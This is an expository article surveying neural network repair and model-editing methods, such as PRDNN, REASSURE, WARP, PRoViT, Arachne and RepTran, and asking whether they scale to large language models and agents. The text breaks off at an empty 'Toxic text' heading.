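# Can Model Repair and Editing Scale to Large Language Models and Agents?

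## What model repair is and what changes when the model is large

Model repair means changing a trained neural network so that it no longer makes a particular class of errors, while its correct behaviour stays the same. Researchers developed most of the methods on small networks, such as image classifiers and the ACAS Xu network, which advises pilots on avoiding collisions. It is unclear whether the methods carry over to large language models with billions of parameters, or to agents, the programs in which such a model acts over many steps. *REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method for the type of network that underlies language models and tests it on images. The paper leaves open whether the method would stay effective on larger models or finish in a practical time.

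### Weights, layers and training

A neural network consists of small computing units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result to the next layer. Researchers measure a network's size by its number of parameters, which are its weights and biases. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), families of language models range from under a billion parameters to many trillions. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion.

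Training sets the network's parameters. The network makes a prediction for an example, the training program measures the error, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After many such steps the network works, but nobody has decided what any single parameter is for. Someone repairing a faulty network therefore has a very long list of numbers to work with, rather than lines of code that a programmer could search for the bug.

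Developers train language models in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on instructions with good responses, on pairs of responses labeled with the one people prefer, and on problems whose answers a program can check. Fine-tuning means any further training that starts from existing weights.

### Inside a Transformer

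Large language models are mostly Transformers. A Transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. From then on it keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream, and a stack of blocks adds to that vector. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, give the height of the stack as 12 to 96 blocks or more. Every block makes two additions. In a shortened form of the notation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

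hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream after block l, aₗ is what the block's attention layer adds, and fₗ is what its feed-forward layer adds.

Attention carries information from one position to another. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector for "it" should include information from the vector for "chicken". The attention layer computes a score between the current position and each earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the earlier positions' contributions.

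The feed-forward layer processes every position separately, with the same weights each time:

FFN(z) = B·σ(A·z + c) + d

The matrix A expands the incoming vector z, typically to four times its length. The function σ is non-linear, and the matrix B returns the result to the original length. The vectors c and d are biases. Most repairs and edits target A and B.

After the last block, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again to get the next one. A paragraph of output takes perhaps a hundred such runs, each using the tokens that earlier runs produced.

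### The repair problem

A repair starts from failures that somebody has collected. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, call these inputs, with their desired outputs, the repair set. Their remain set holds inputs that the network already handles correctly and must go on handling correctly. Write f(x; W) for the output of a network with weights W on input x. The task is then to find the smallest change Δ to the weights such that

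f(x; W + Δ) = y for every pair (x, y) in the repair set, and

f(x; W + Δ) = f(x; W) for every x in the remain set.

These two conditions are not enough, because a lookup table of the failing inputs and their correct answers would satisfy both without fixing the next failure of the same kind. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) therefore separates the failures users have observed from similar ones not yet observed, and requires the repair to fix both. The developer cannot add this third requirement, generalisation, to the equations as a constraint, because the unobserved inputs are not available. The only way to check it is to hold some failures out of the repair and test the repaired model on them.

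*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues that making the smallest sufficient change helps keep the repair local and so preserve behavior that was already correct. This is plausible as a tendency, but it is not guaranteed. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) gives a counterexample in which changing one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects the misclassified point but can still take the network far from its original performance elsewhere. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) notes more generally that a single weight can affect the output everywhere. The size of Δ is therefore a convenient proxy for side effects, but they still need to be measured directly.

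Ishimoto and colleagues measure success and damage with two fractions, both calculated on test inputs that the repair procedure never used. The repair rate is the share of targeted errors that the changed model now gets right. The break rate is the share of previously correct inputs that it now gets wrong. (Other papers report drawdown, the loss of accuracy on inputs that needed no repair.) The two rates are easy to misread side by side because their denominators are very different. In one benchmark that Ishimoto and colleagues built, the test set held 21 images with the targeted error and roughly 9,100 images that the model classified correctly. A break rate of 1% there would mean about 91 newly broken images, more than four times the number of targeted errors. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse the targeted error is than an ordinary one, which neither rate measures.

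Experimenters who damage a network on purpose can also check whether a repair restores the original weights. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from recovering the task and from preserving other behaviour, and they show why with a small example. Two weights have the values (1, 2), and the damage adds (3, 0). Subtracting the damage restores (1, 2), while a cruder repair that sets the first component to zero gives (0, 2). Both may remove the fault, but the second leaves a network that differs from the original in ways the task score may not reveal.

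### Editing, fine-tuning and other ways to change behaviour

Model editing uses some of the same techniques as model repair but handles a different kind of request. An edit request pairs one prompt with its new desired output, and the method writes exactly that association into the weights. The edit has to generalize only to paraphrases of the prompt. Ishimoto and colleagues distinguish this from a repair request, which is a set of misclassified inputs that share a type of misbehaviour. The repair must also work on unseen inputs of that type.

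The standard measures for editing reflect this. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates them with the presidency of Mexico. An edit is reliable if the model answers "Claudia Sheinbaum" to the question that the edit targeted. It has generality if the model gives the same answer when asked who currently leads the country, and locality if answers about unrelated matters stay the same. But if a model tends to overlook the word "not" in instructions, the correction can't be stated as a single fact. The developer can only show it examples of prompts where it went wrong and hope that the change carries over to new prompts, which may concern other subjects and share few words with the examples. Success at editing facts is therefore weak evidence that a method can repair this kind of behavior.

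Developers have further options, and the table sets them beside repair and editing.

| Technique | What changes | What the developer starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Usually a small part of the weights | Failing inputs that share a fault, and inputs to preserve |
| Editing | Usually a small part of the weights | One prompt and its new output |
| Fine-tuning | Often all the weights, through further training | A dataset of wanted behaviour |
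| Retraining | All the weights, from the beginning | The full training data, perhaps revised |
| Prompting | The text that goes into the model | An instruction or some worked examples |
| Output filtering | The text that reaches the user | A rule or classifier for bad output |

Repair and fine-tuning overlap. *PRUNE* (2025) and Li and Wang's *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (2025) both list fine-tuning among the repair methods, next to direct changes of parameters and patches that add new components to the network. It seems most useful to treat fine-tuning as a tool for repair, provided somebody checks the result against a remain set and unseen failures. Its known weakness is that it lowers the average error over its dataset, and nothing in that objective protects a particular answer that was right before. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues,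 fine-tuning a full layer corrected every example in the repair set but generalised worst to new attacks among the methods they compared.

Prompting does not change the weights. Jurafsky and Martin note that what a model picks up from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends, unless the software supplies the text again each time. One line of work retrieves suitable examples, puts them before the question and calls this "in-context knowledge editing". *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it for a model with frozen parameters, so it is a form of prompting even though it is called editing. Filters also leave the weights unchanged, so whatever in the model produced the bad text is still there, and Li and Wang observe that filters often add delay. But prompts and filters may be the only options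 for customers of a company that keeps its weights private.

"Repair" can also mean fixing the program that trains a network. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) studies faults in that program, such as a wrong learning rate, an unsuitable loss function or badly prepared data. Fixing them means correcting the program or its settings, then retraining the model or training it further. This differs from patching a finished model, but faulty weights can result from such mistakes in training.

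### What differs at scale

*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network as an illustration. The network sorts handwritten digits into ten classes, has two layers with 16 units in the first, and gets 98% of 600 test digits right. If the images are 28 by 28 pixels, a common format for such digits, it has 12,704 weights. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. With the typical fourfold expansion, each feed-forward layer would hold about 134 million weights. All 32 would hold 4.3 billion, excluding the attention layers, which is about 340,000 times as many weights as the digit classifier has.

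The most obvious consequence is that a repair method has more weights to search. Ishimoto and colleagues let their procedure adjust 472 weights, which is 0.01% of one feed-forward layer in their image model. The same share of the larger layer is about 13,400 weights, and there are 32 layers to choose from. It is unclear whether a method can still find the right weights, and good values for them, with much less computation than training. The number of weights to adjust may not need to grow with the model, but the image experiments cannot settle that.

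Large language models also differ from the digit classifier in their type of output, which may be a more awkward difference than size. The classifier returns one of ten labels, so "correct" and "unchanged" have exact meanings. A language model returns text, and many different texts can answer a question well. Two versions of a model may word the same answer differently without either being broken. Each token becomes input for the next, so one altered choice early on can also change the rest of a long answer. Bolla and colleagues cite earlier work by Rosati and others in which short-answer tests of edited models captured different behaviour from evaluations of long texts. This leaves open whether a correction that shows up in the next few words lasts over several pages, and which tests would detect it if it did not.

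Each block in the model works on the sum of what all earlier blocks have added to the residual stream, so a change in an early layer alters the input of every later layer. A wrong answer may come from one layer's contribution or from many small ones. Li and Wang give this spread as a reason why faults in large models are hard to locate and why interventions risk disturbing unrelated behaviour. Researchers can rank layers or neurons by their apparent responsibility for an output, but Bolla and colleagues cite a finding by Hase and others that such scores can predict poorly where an edit will work. It is still unclear how much localisation helps a repair, and whether a large model's faults are compact enough for a small change to remove them.

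Preservation is also harder to measure in a large model. The digit classifier has one job, so a few hundred held-out digits give a fair estimate of how well it does that job after a repair, even though nobody can test it on every possible image. A general language model translates, writes code, gives medical information and refuses certain requests, and its users keep finding new things to do with it, so any remain set covers only a small part of its behaviour. For example, the feedback that Bolla and colleagues supplied during their repairs included a check of retained behaviour on eight sentences, and they describe their preservation tests as limited in length and coverage. Such tests don't show how much damage a repair could do on other inputs.

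With agents, the fault may lie outside the network. Jurafsky and Martin describe an agent as a language model that can act by calling other programs, such as a search engine, a database or a supplier's ordering system. In a common design, the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool, receives the result as text, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. The first text it receives is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can run to thousands of tokens. If such an agent orders the wrong part, the cause could be the weights, but it could equally be an ambiguous line in the system prompt, an outdated database entry, or a tool that returned the wrong record five steps earlier. Changing the weights to fix an outdated database entry would at best teach the model to work around it. The first questions for agents are therefore how often the fault is in the weights and whether a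 developer can find that out before editing them.

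## Mathematical guarantees and how far they reach

The strongest evidence that a repair works is a proof. Provable repair methods turn the repair set into constraints on the weights and search for weights that satisfy all of them, or report that they found none. The methods in this section all repair networks that choose from a fixed set of outputs, such as image labels. Their guarantees cover inputs the developer listed or, in some cases, every input in a region the developer described. The largest language model they were tested on, BERT, has about 110 million parameters.

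### Turning a repair into a linear problem

The non-linear function in each layer makes it hard to solve for the weights. In many small networks this function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given input, some units are therefore on and the others are off. As long as this activation pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region.

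Changing a weight changes the output within each region and also moves the borders between regions, so an input can land in a different one. Moving the borders makes the search very hard. According to *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier exact method could repair only three points of an ACAS Xu network after running for a few days.

The paper's own method, PRDNN, removes the second effect by duplicating the network. One copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and only decides which units are on. The other copy, the value channel, computes the output using those on and off settings. If the repair changes a single layer of the value channel by Δ, no border moves, and the output on input x is exactly

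N′(x; Δ) = N(x) + JₓΔ

where the matrix Jₓ records how strongly each weight in that layer affects each output. This holds for changes of any size. A requirement such as "the score for squirrel must exceed the score for sea lion" then becomes a linear inequality in Δ, and finding the smallest suitable Δ is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. If the program has no solution, the developer has a proof that no change to that layer of the value channel will do.

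### A worked example

Suppose that the last layer of a network receives the vector v = (1, 2) and has to choose between classes A and B. Subtracting B's weights from A's gives two gap weights. Multiplying them by v and adding a constant gives the gap, the amount by which A's score exceeds B's. The input belongs to A, but its gap is −0.5, so the network answers B. The developer wants a gap of at least +0.1, which means that the change (δ₁, δ₂) to the gap weights must satisfy

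δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≥ 0.6

Many changes would do. The shortest one points in the same direction as v:

δ = 0.6 × (1, 2) / (1² + 2²) = (0.12, 0.24)

This raises the gap by 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.6, as required. (Minimising ordinary length makes this a quadratic program. PRDNN minimises either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change, which keeps the program linear. The smallest sum here comes from changing only the second weight, by 0.3.)

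Suppose the remain set contains an input u = (2, 1), which belongs to B and has a gap of −0.1. The repair would raise that gap by 0.48, making it positive, and the model would misclassify u. The developer therefore adds the constraint 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 0, which keeps u's gap from rising. The shortest change that satisfies both constraints is (−0.2, 0.4), which is about 1.7 times as long as before and so carries a greater risk of side effects.

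Constraints can also conflict. For example, two more B inputs, (0, 2) and (2, 2), might each have a gap of −0.5 that must stay at −0.1 or below, so each gap can rise by at most 0.4. But v lies halfway between them, so its gap changes by the average of their changes and can't rise by more than 0.4 either. It needs to rise by 0.6, so no weights in this layer satisfy all three requirements. The developer has to drop one of the inputs or repair an earlier layer, which would move the vectors.

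Real layers take in hundreds of numbers, which makes the constraints easier to satisfy, but conflicts still occur. PRDNN's largest test used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, and 752 photographs that such networks commonly misclassify. It found a repair in seven of the ten layers tried, ran out of time on one, and proved that no repair existed in the other two. The best repaired network lost 5.3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images, while fine-tuning lost 13 to 15.

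### From single inputs to whole regions

A developer may want a network to be correct on every input in a continuous range. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* uses the example of a clean image of a digit and the same image in fog. Every point on the straight line between the two images is the digit in some amount of fog, and the network should read all of them correctly. The line is a simple example of a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

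PRDNN cuts the polytope along the borders of the linear regions. The output is linear within each piece, so if the network meets the requirement at the corners of a piece, it also meets it everywhere in between. The repair cannot move the borders, because the activation channel is fixed. PRDNN can therefore cover infinitely many inputs by applying the method for single inputs to a finite list of corners. For 100 fog lines and a digit classifier with 88,010 parameters, the list had 16,024 corners.

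Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5% but lowered accuracy on clean digits by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with one choice of settings did better on both, gaining 60 points on foggy digits and losing 3.2 on clean ones, although another choice lost 31 points on clean digits. The proof guaranteed PRDNN's repair on the 100 lines, but it did not make PRDNN the better repair method for foggy digits in general.

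PRDNN's guarantee also doesn't limit what happens to inputs outside the polytope. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* addresses this with a method called REASSURE, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network to the output. One part of the patch computes the correction. The other part equals one inside the faulty linear region and drops steeply to zero outside it, which switches the correction off. If the drop is steep enough, two things hold:

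- in any linear region that does not touch the faulty one, the output is exactly what it was before;
- any neighbouring region that met the specification still meets it.

This is a much stronger guarantee about side effects, and it held up in tests. When REASSURE repaired 87 faulty regions in a simplified collision-avoidance network, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. When PRDNN repaired the same regions, accuracy fell to 85.6%.

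Such a local correction hardly generalises. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on digits with 15 kinds of corruption, giving each method 100 corrupted images to repair. REASSURE fixed all of them and left accuracy on clean digits at 96.29%, but on other images with the same corruptions, average accuracy only rose from 75.26% to 75.39%. Ma and colleagues liken the method to a look-up table. Strict locality conflicts with generalisation here because a repair that also fixes unseen failures has to change the output on inputs that nobody listed.

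REASSURE's proof also depends on ReLU. The largest test of REASSURE was on a modified AlexNet with about 60 million parameters, where the patch started from a late hidden layer to keep the computation manageable. The locality guarantee therefore applies to the vectors in that layer rather than to the input images.

### Larger regions

Both PRDNN and REASSURE alter the network's architecture. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a method that leaves the architecture unchanged. It adds constraints that hold the activation pattern fixed, and it handles a region through its corners. The difficulty is that a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, which is 65,536 for 16 dimensions. Ma and colleagues report that APRNN needed more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory for one 16-dimensional region. If all 784 pixels of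 a digit image may vary, the region has about 10^236 corners.

PRDNN has a similar problem because the expected number of linear regions in an n-dimensional polytope grows roughly as mⁿ for a network with m units, and the software for finding these regions works only in one or two dimensions. The PRDNN experiments therefore repaired an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, using ten two-dimensional slices of the input space.

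ProRepair, Ma and colleagues' own method, splits the network into an early part that extracts features and a late part that classifies them. For each failing input, it finds a small box of feature vectors that the late part provably classifies correctly. It then trains the early part, using the centre of the box as the target, until the input's features satisfy the required property. It does not use corners or activation patterns.

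To repair a region, ProRepair looks for an input on which the network badly violates the requirement, corrects the network's behavior on that input, and uses a verifier to check whether the whole region is now correct. The verifier is a program that computes limits the network's output provably cannot exceed anywhere in the region. If these limits are too loose to show whether the region is correct, ProRepair splits the region in two and continues with each half.

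The experiments covered six benchmarks: handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs, two collections of small photographs, and ACAS Xu. ProRepair fixed all 36 ACAS Xu networks that violated a safety property, while APRNN fixed 8. ProRepair also generalised better than the other methods on the corrupted digits, at 88%. The largest networks were ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Their standard versions have about 11 million and 138 million parameters, though versions for images this small usually have fewer. On those networks, the guarantee covered single inputs, 50 in the main test.

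The verifier limits which repairs can be guaranteed over a whole region of inputs. Ma and colleagues let 160 input values of a small photograph vary and repaired 41 of 50 cases with their most precise verifier, but none with the least precise. They say verifiers of this kind can handle networks of up to around 100,000 neurons. The 32-layer language model described in the previous section would have about 524,000 units in its feed-forward layers, and it runs them again for every token in the prompt.

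### Transformers: the final layer and the one before it

Transformers don't divide into linear regions. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and feed-forward layers often use a smooth function such as GELU instead of ReLU. The obvious workaround is to keep everything before the final layer fixed and repair only that layer. Because it is linear, the repair is the same kind of problem as the worked example, however large the rest of the network is.

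Nawas, Tao and Thakur took this approach with PRoViT in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*. Ishimoto and colleagues later compared their own method with PRoViT. The main experiment used two models that sort images into 1,000 classes. The larger one, ViT-L/32, has about 300 million parameters. The standard linear program compares the right label with all the others for each image to be repaired, so the number of constraints is the number of labels times the number of images. This program ran out of memory above 700 images.

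PRoViT changes only the final-layer weights for labels that occur in the repair set. It requires each image's correct label to score higher than the original model's highest score for that image, so it needs no separate constraints for the labels whose weights stay fixed. For 2,000 images spanning four labels, this reduces the number of constraints from about two million to about 10,000. For 700 images, the running time fell from 28,115 seconds to 261.

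On ViT-L/32, the linear program fixed all 10,000 weather-corrupted images in the repair set and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.02 points. Accuracy on unseen corrupted images of the same 20 classes rose by about 32 points. Adding a round of fine-tuning before the linear program raised this gain to 38 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.74 points. It is unclear how well these results carry over to other networks. On ResNet152, which is not a Transformer, the linear program reduced accuracy by 11 points with only 2,000 images, and Nawas and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

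Language classifiers have fewer classes, often only two. With two classes, only the difference between the final layer's two rows of weights matters, so a layer that takes in 768 numbers gives the solver only 768 values to adjust. One experiment by Hsu and colleagues used 108 repair inputs and 800 remain inputs, which already impose more constraints than that. Their method, WARP, therefore changes the layer before the final one, which has a 768 by 768 grid of weights.

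A non-linear function now sits between the changed weights and the output, so the gap no longer depends linearly on the change. WARP uses a first-order approximation, which treats the function as a straight line near its current value:

gap(W + ΔW) ≈ gap(W) + (w_y − w_c)ᵀ J ΔW v

Here v is the vector entering the repaired layer, ΔW is the change to that layer's weights, and J holds the slope of the non-linear function at each unit. The vectors w_y and w_c are the final-layer weights for the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class. A quadratic program finds a small ΔW that gives every repair input a gap of at least 1.0 and every remain input a gap of at least 0.3. The linear approximation is accurate only for small changes, so WARP recomputes it after each step and solves again. Four to six rounds were enough in the experiments.

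Hsu and colleagues state three guarantees:

1. If the procedure converges, every repair input has a gap of at least the chosen margin.
2. Every remain input keeps its own margin, as far as the first-order approximation holds.
3. Around each repaired input there is a radius within which the answer cannot change. It equals gap / 2L, where L is an upper limit on how fast the gap can change as v moves.

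The first guarantee is sound because the procedure stops early only once the real network passes the test, but the network may never pass for a given model and repair set. The second is approximate until someone checks it on the real network. When Hsu and colleagues did so, 786 of 800 remain inputs had the full margin in the worst case, and the other 14 were still classified correctly. The third applies to the vector v, not the text, so a developer cannot tell from a radius of 0.02, the average for BERT on film reviews, which rewordings of a review are safe.

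The tests used DistilBERT, which has about 66 million parameters, and BERT. One task was to judge whether a review is positive, and the other was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The repair sets held 47 to 108 inputs that attackers had altered to fool classifiers. WARP corrected all of them and preserved the classification of every input in the remain set. Against new attacks on the review task, DistilBERT's accuracy rose from 22% to 69% and BERT's from 23% to 65%. On the sentence task, accuracy rose by only 7 to 9 points.

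The damage appears on a separate set of inputs that the models classified correctly just before the repair but that WARP did not protect. After a repair that fixed 108 reviews, DistilBERT misclassified 8.6% of the unprotected reviews, or about 172 of 2,000. On the sentence task, it misclassified about 81 of 500 unprotected inputs after a repair that fixed 47. The guarantee held for every input it covered, including 800 reviews from the same collection as the unprotected ones. A fine-tuned adapter, which has no guarantee, kept 97.5% of the unprotected reviews correct but fixed only 76% of the repair set.

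Before the repair, WARP briefly fine-tunes the layer and the classifier so that the gap responds more strongly to changes. Hsu and colleagues then choose the remain inputs based on the fine-tuned model's answers. The guarantee therefore preserves the fine-tuned model's behaviour and doesn't cover anything that the fine-tuning itself changed.

### Why the proofs do not carry over to text generation

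For the methods above, the papers report no tests on models that generate text, let alone ones with more than a billion parameters. Hsu and colleagues leave generative tasks to future work, and Nawas and colleagues do the same for language tasks in general.

Smooth activation functions are probably the least serious obstacle. PRDNN's method for single inputs already works with them, and Ma and colleagues repaired networks that use GELU. Verifiers are also improving. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) describes a way to construct provable bounds for a wide range of functions without deriving each one by hand, and the method verified more properties than specialised techniques on most of the benchmarks tested. But a verifier still has to compute these bounds through dozens of blocks, and they tend to get looser with every layer.

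The number of constraints also grows. A language model chooses from perhaps 100,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 labels for an image classifier, and it makes a new choice for every token of the answer. In the standard form, a repair set of 100 prompts with 20-token answers would need about 200 million constraints. PRoViT's shortcut would remove most of them, so this looks like an engineering problem.

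The hardest part is the specification, the mathematical statement of what counts as a correct output. For an image of a squirrel, the squirrel label must get the highest score. Nobody has a comparable formula for "a helpful and accurate answer to this medical question", so a solver can't enforce that requirement.

A developer could specify one exact answer, token by token. Choosing each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it, is then a classification problem with a known right label. But this treats every other good answer as an error, so the solver will change weights to suppress acceptable wordings, which leaves less freedom to fix the real fault. The specification also holds only if the program always picks the highest-scoring token, but many programs sample from the probabilities. If the right token's score is 1.0 above that of a single serious rival, the margin that WARP used,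 its probability is about 73%. With sampling, twenty such tokens in a row would come out as specified about 0.2% of the time.

The alternative is to allow several answers. A linear program can't express "either this or that", so even two answers are a problem. In the PRDNN experiments, one ACAS Xu property permits two advisories, so the repair required, at each point, whichever of the two the faulty network already scored higher. Other types of solver can handle such choices, but an answer with 20 positions and two acceptable tokens at each has more than a million acceptable forms. A second model could judge the answers instead, but the proof would then have to cover the judge's network too, and it would show only that the judge gives a high score.

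Input regions are just as hard to specify. Every point on the line between a clean image and a foggy one is also an image, but most points on the line between two words' vectors don't correspond to any word. A paraphrase can also lie far from the original sentence, so it's unclear what region a developer should specify to cover "all the ways of asking this question".

Some requirements on text have an exact form, for example that the first token of the reply to a certain prompt must be "No". Guaranteeing these in a model with billions of parameters may already be possible, since a final-layer repair only needs the vector that the frozen part of the model produces. If the repair set involved 50 different tokens and the vectors were 4,096 numbers long, the solver would have about 205,000 weights to set. But these weights also affect the score of "No" in every other prompt, and a language model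 uses its common tokens in almost everything it writes. Limited side effects in an image classifier, where the repair touches 20 labels out of 1,000, are therefore not good evidence that side effects would be limited in a language model.

The guarantee would also cover only one exact prompt. If a user adds a word or the operator edits the system prompt, the final layer receives a different vector, and the proof no longer applies unless that vector falls within a certified radius.

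## Repairing errors that models make on their own

A developer who can't write a formula for correct output can still collect failures, change some weights, and count what improved and what got worse. This gives no guarantee, but it needs only examples, so researchers have been able to try it on models that generate text. In most of the experiments below, the errors came from ordinary training and nobody knows which weights a perfect repair would change, so the evidence comes from comparisons. A method that selects weights carefully should at least do better than one that selects them at random, and ideally better than training the model a little more.

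### Searching for new weights

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) describes Arachne, a method that later papers often use as a baseline. Arachne first gives two scores to each weight that leads into the output layer. The gradient loss measures how strongly the error on the failing inputs responds to a small change in the weight. The forward impact is the weight multiplied by the value that reaches it, which is the weight's contribution to the output.

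A weight can score high on one measure and low on the other, so Arachne keeps the Pareto front, meaning every weight that no other weight beats on both. If three weights score (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5), the first two stay and the third drops out because the second beats it on both.

Arachne then searches for new values for the selected weights with particle swarm optimisation. The search keeps 100 candidate sets of values and moves each one towards the best sets found so far, for up to 100 rounds. It rates a candidate by

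fitness = (N_fixed + 1) / (L_fail + 1) + (N_kept + 1) / (L_ok + 1)

Here N_fixed is the number of failing inputs that the network now gets right, and N_kept is the number of the 200 protected inputs that it still gets right. L_fail and L_ok are the network's losses on the failing and protected inputs, respectively. The search uses these losses to measure progress even when no answer has changed yet.

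Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on pictures of clothing, German traffic signs, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In most experiments they stopped training early so the networks would make enough errors. Arachne repaired a single misclassified image in 20% to 63% of runs, depending on the dataset, while choosing weights at random never worked.

The CIFAR-10 network's most common error was labeling cats as dogs. Arachne reduced this error by 21.3% on test images, mostly by shifting the boundary between the two classes, which corrected about 90 cat images but caused new errors on about 51 dog images. Across all ten classes, it corrected 106 test images and caused 98 new errors. When Sohn and colleagues instead retrained the network on the same failing and protected images, they corrected 549 test images and caused 452 new errors. Retraining changed far more answers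 than Arachne did, but it also left the network more accurate.

Only one experiment used fully trained networks. On CIFAR-10, Arachne attempted 20 single-image repairs in a row and completed 15. Accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers.

Other methods select the weights differently. CARE, from 2022, estimates the causal effect of each neuron on the output, then adjusts the neurons it identifies as responsible for the error, again with a particle swarm. NeuRecover, which Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues presented the same year, uses copies of the network saved during training. If the network used to get an input right and now gets it wrong, the weights that changed in between are likely causes. In tests on three datasets, NeuRecover often broke less than a quarter as many correct inputs as the existing search method. However, it needs the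 saved copies, which a model's developer may have but its customers usually don't.

### RepTran and the vision Transformer

RepTran, the method of Ishimoto and colleagues, builds on Arachne. It changes weights in the feed-forward layer of the last block, which in their vision Transformer has about 4.7 million weights. It starts with a score for each hidden unit i between the layer's two matrices:

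VDiff(i) = | Σⱼ |Cᵢⱼ(correct)| − Σⱼ |Cᵢⱼ(wrong)| |

MisAct(i) = average activation of unit i on the misclassified images

NeuronScore(i) = VDiff(i) × MisAct(i), after rescaling both to between 0 and 1

Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of units i and j, a measure of how much their activations vary together. A unit gets a high score if it varies differently on misclassified images than on correct ones and is also strongly active on the misclassified ones. RepTran then combines this with Arachne's two scores, forward impact (FI) and gradient loss (GL), to rate each weight w attached to the unit:

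Suspiciousness(w) = p · FI(w) · NeuronScore(i) + (1 − p) · GL(w) · NeuronScore(i)

The main experiments rescale each product to between 0 and 1, set p to 0.5, and select the 472 weights with the highest ratings. Differential evolution then searches for new values for these weights. It also keeps a population of candidates, and makes new ones by adding the scaled difference between two candidates to a third. A new candidate replaces the old one if it scores better. The score is the average result on correctly classified images plus ten times the average result on the targeted errors.

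The 18 benchmarks came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. For each dataset, Ishimoto and colleagues took the three worst cases of each of three kinds of error: one class mistaken for another particular class, images wrongly assigned to a class (false positives), and images of a class that the model missed (false negatives). Only 14 to 56 failing images were available for each repair.

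On unseen images, RepTran fixed an average of 74.7% of the targeted errors, while Arachne, applied to the same layer, fixed 17.1%. RepTran was also faster, taking 476 seconds against 621, because its search usually stopped early. It fixed about 48% of false positives on average, compared with 88% and 89% for the other two kinds of error, probably because false positives for one class can come from many other classes and so have less in common.

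RepTran's average break rate was 1.5%, compared with 0.2% for Arachne. In the benchmark with the highest repair rate, RepTran fixed 20 of 21 targeted errors and broke about 82 images that the model had classified correctly. In the worst case for side effects, it fixed about 12 of 13 targeted errors and broke roughly 490 images. These counts leave out any other errors that the repair fixed, so they don't give the net change in accuracy.

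Most of RepTran's advantage over Arachne seems to come from the number of weights it changes. Arachne's Pareto front contained 11 weights on average, compared with RepTran's 472. When Ishimoto and colleagues used Arachne's scores to select 472 weights, the difference nearly disappeared. On a combined measure of repair and preservation, RepTran scored 0.914 on CIFAR-100 and Arachne with 472 weights scored 0.908. Their scores on Tiny-ImageNet were just as close. The choice of weights also matters, since 472 randomly selected weights scored only 0.141 on CIFAR-100.

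Yet the two scoring methods mostly selected different weights. Their median overlap corresponds to two equal-sized sets sharing about 23% of their members. If largely different sets of weights can repair the same error about equally well, calling either set *the* faulty weights is misleading. The methods seem to find weights that can be changed to repair the error, which need not be the weights that caused it.

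Ishimoto and colleagues also tested a PRoViT variant that fine-tuned the same layer until the model classified every image in the repair set correctly. On average, it fixed 10% more of the unseen targeted errors than RepTran and took 84% less time, but broke 20% more images. These averages understate how well it did. It took at least 97% less time in 17 of the 18 benchmarks and broke fewer images than RepTran in 10 of them. More than half of the average difference in breakage comes from a single benchmark, where it broke about three times as many images. Ishimoto and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's speed and higher break rate to overfitting, but overfitting should have made it fix fewer unseen errors than RepTran, and it fixed more.

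All these results are for an image classifier with about 86 million parameters.

### Toxic text

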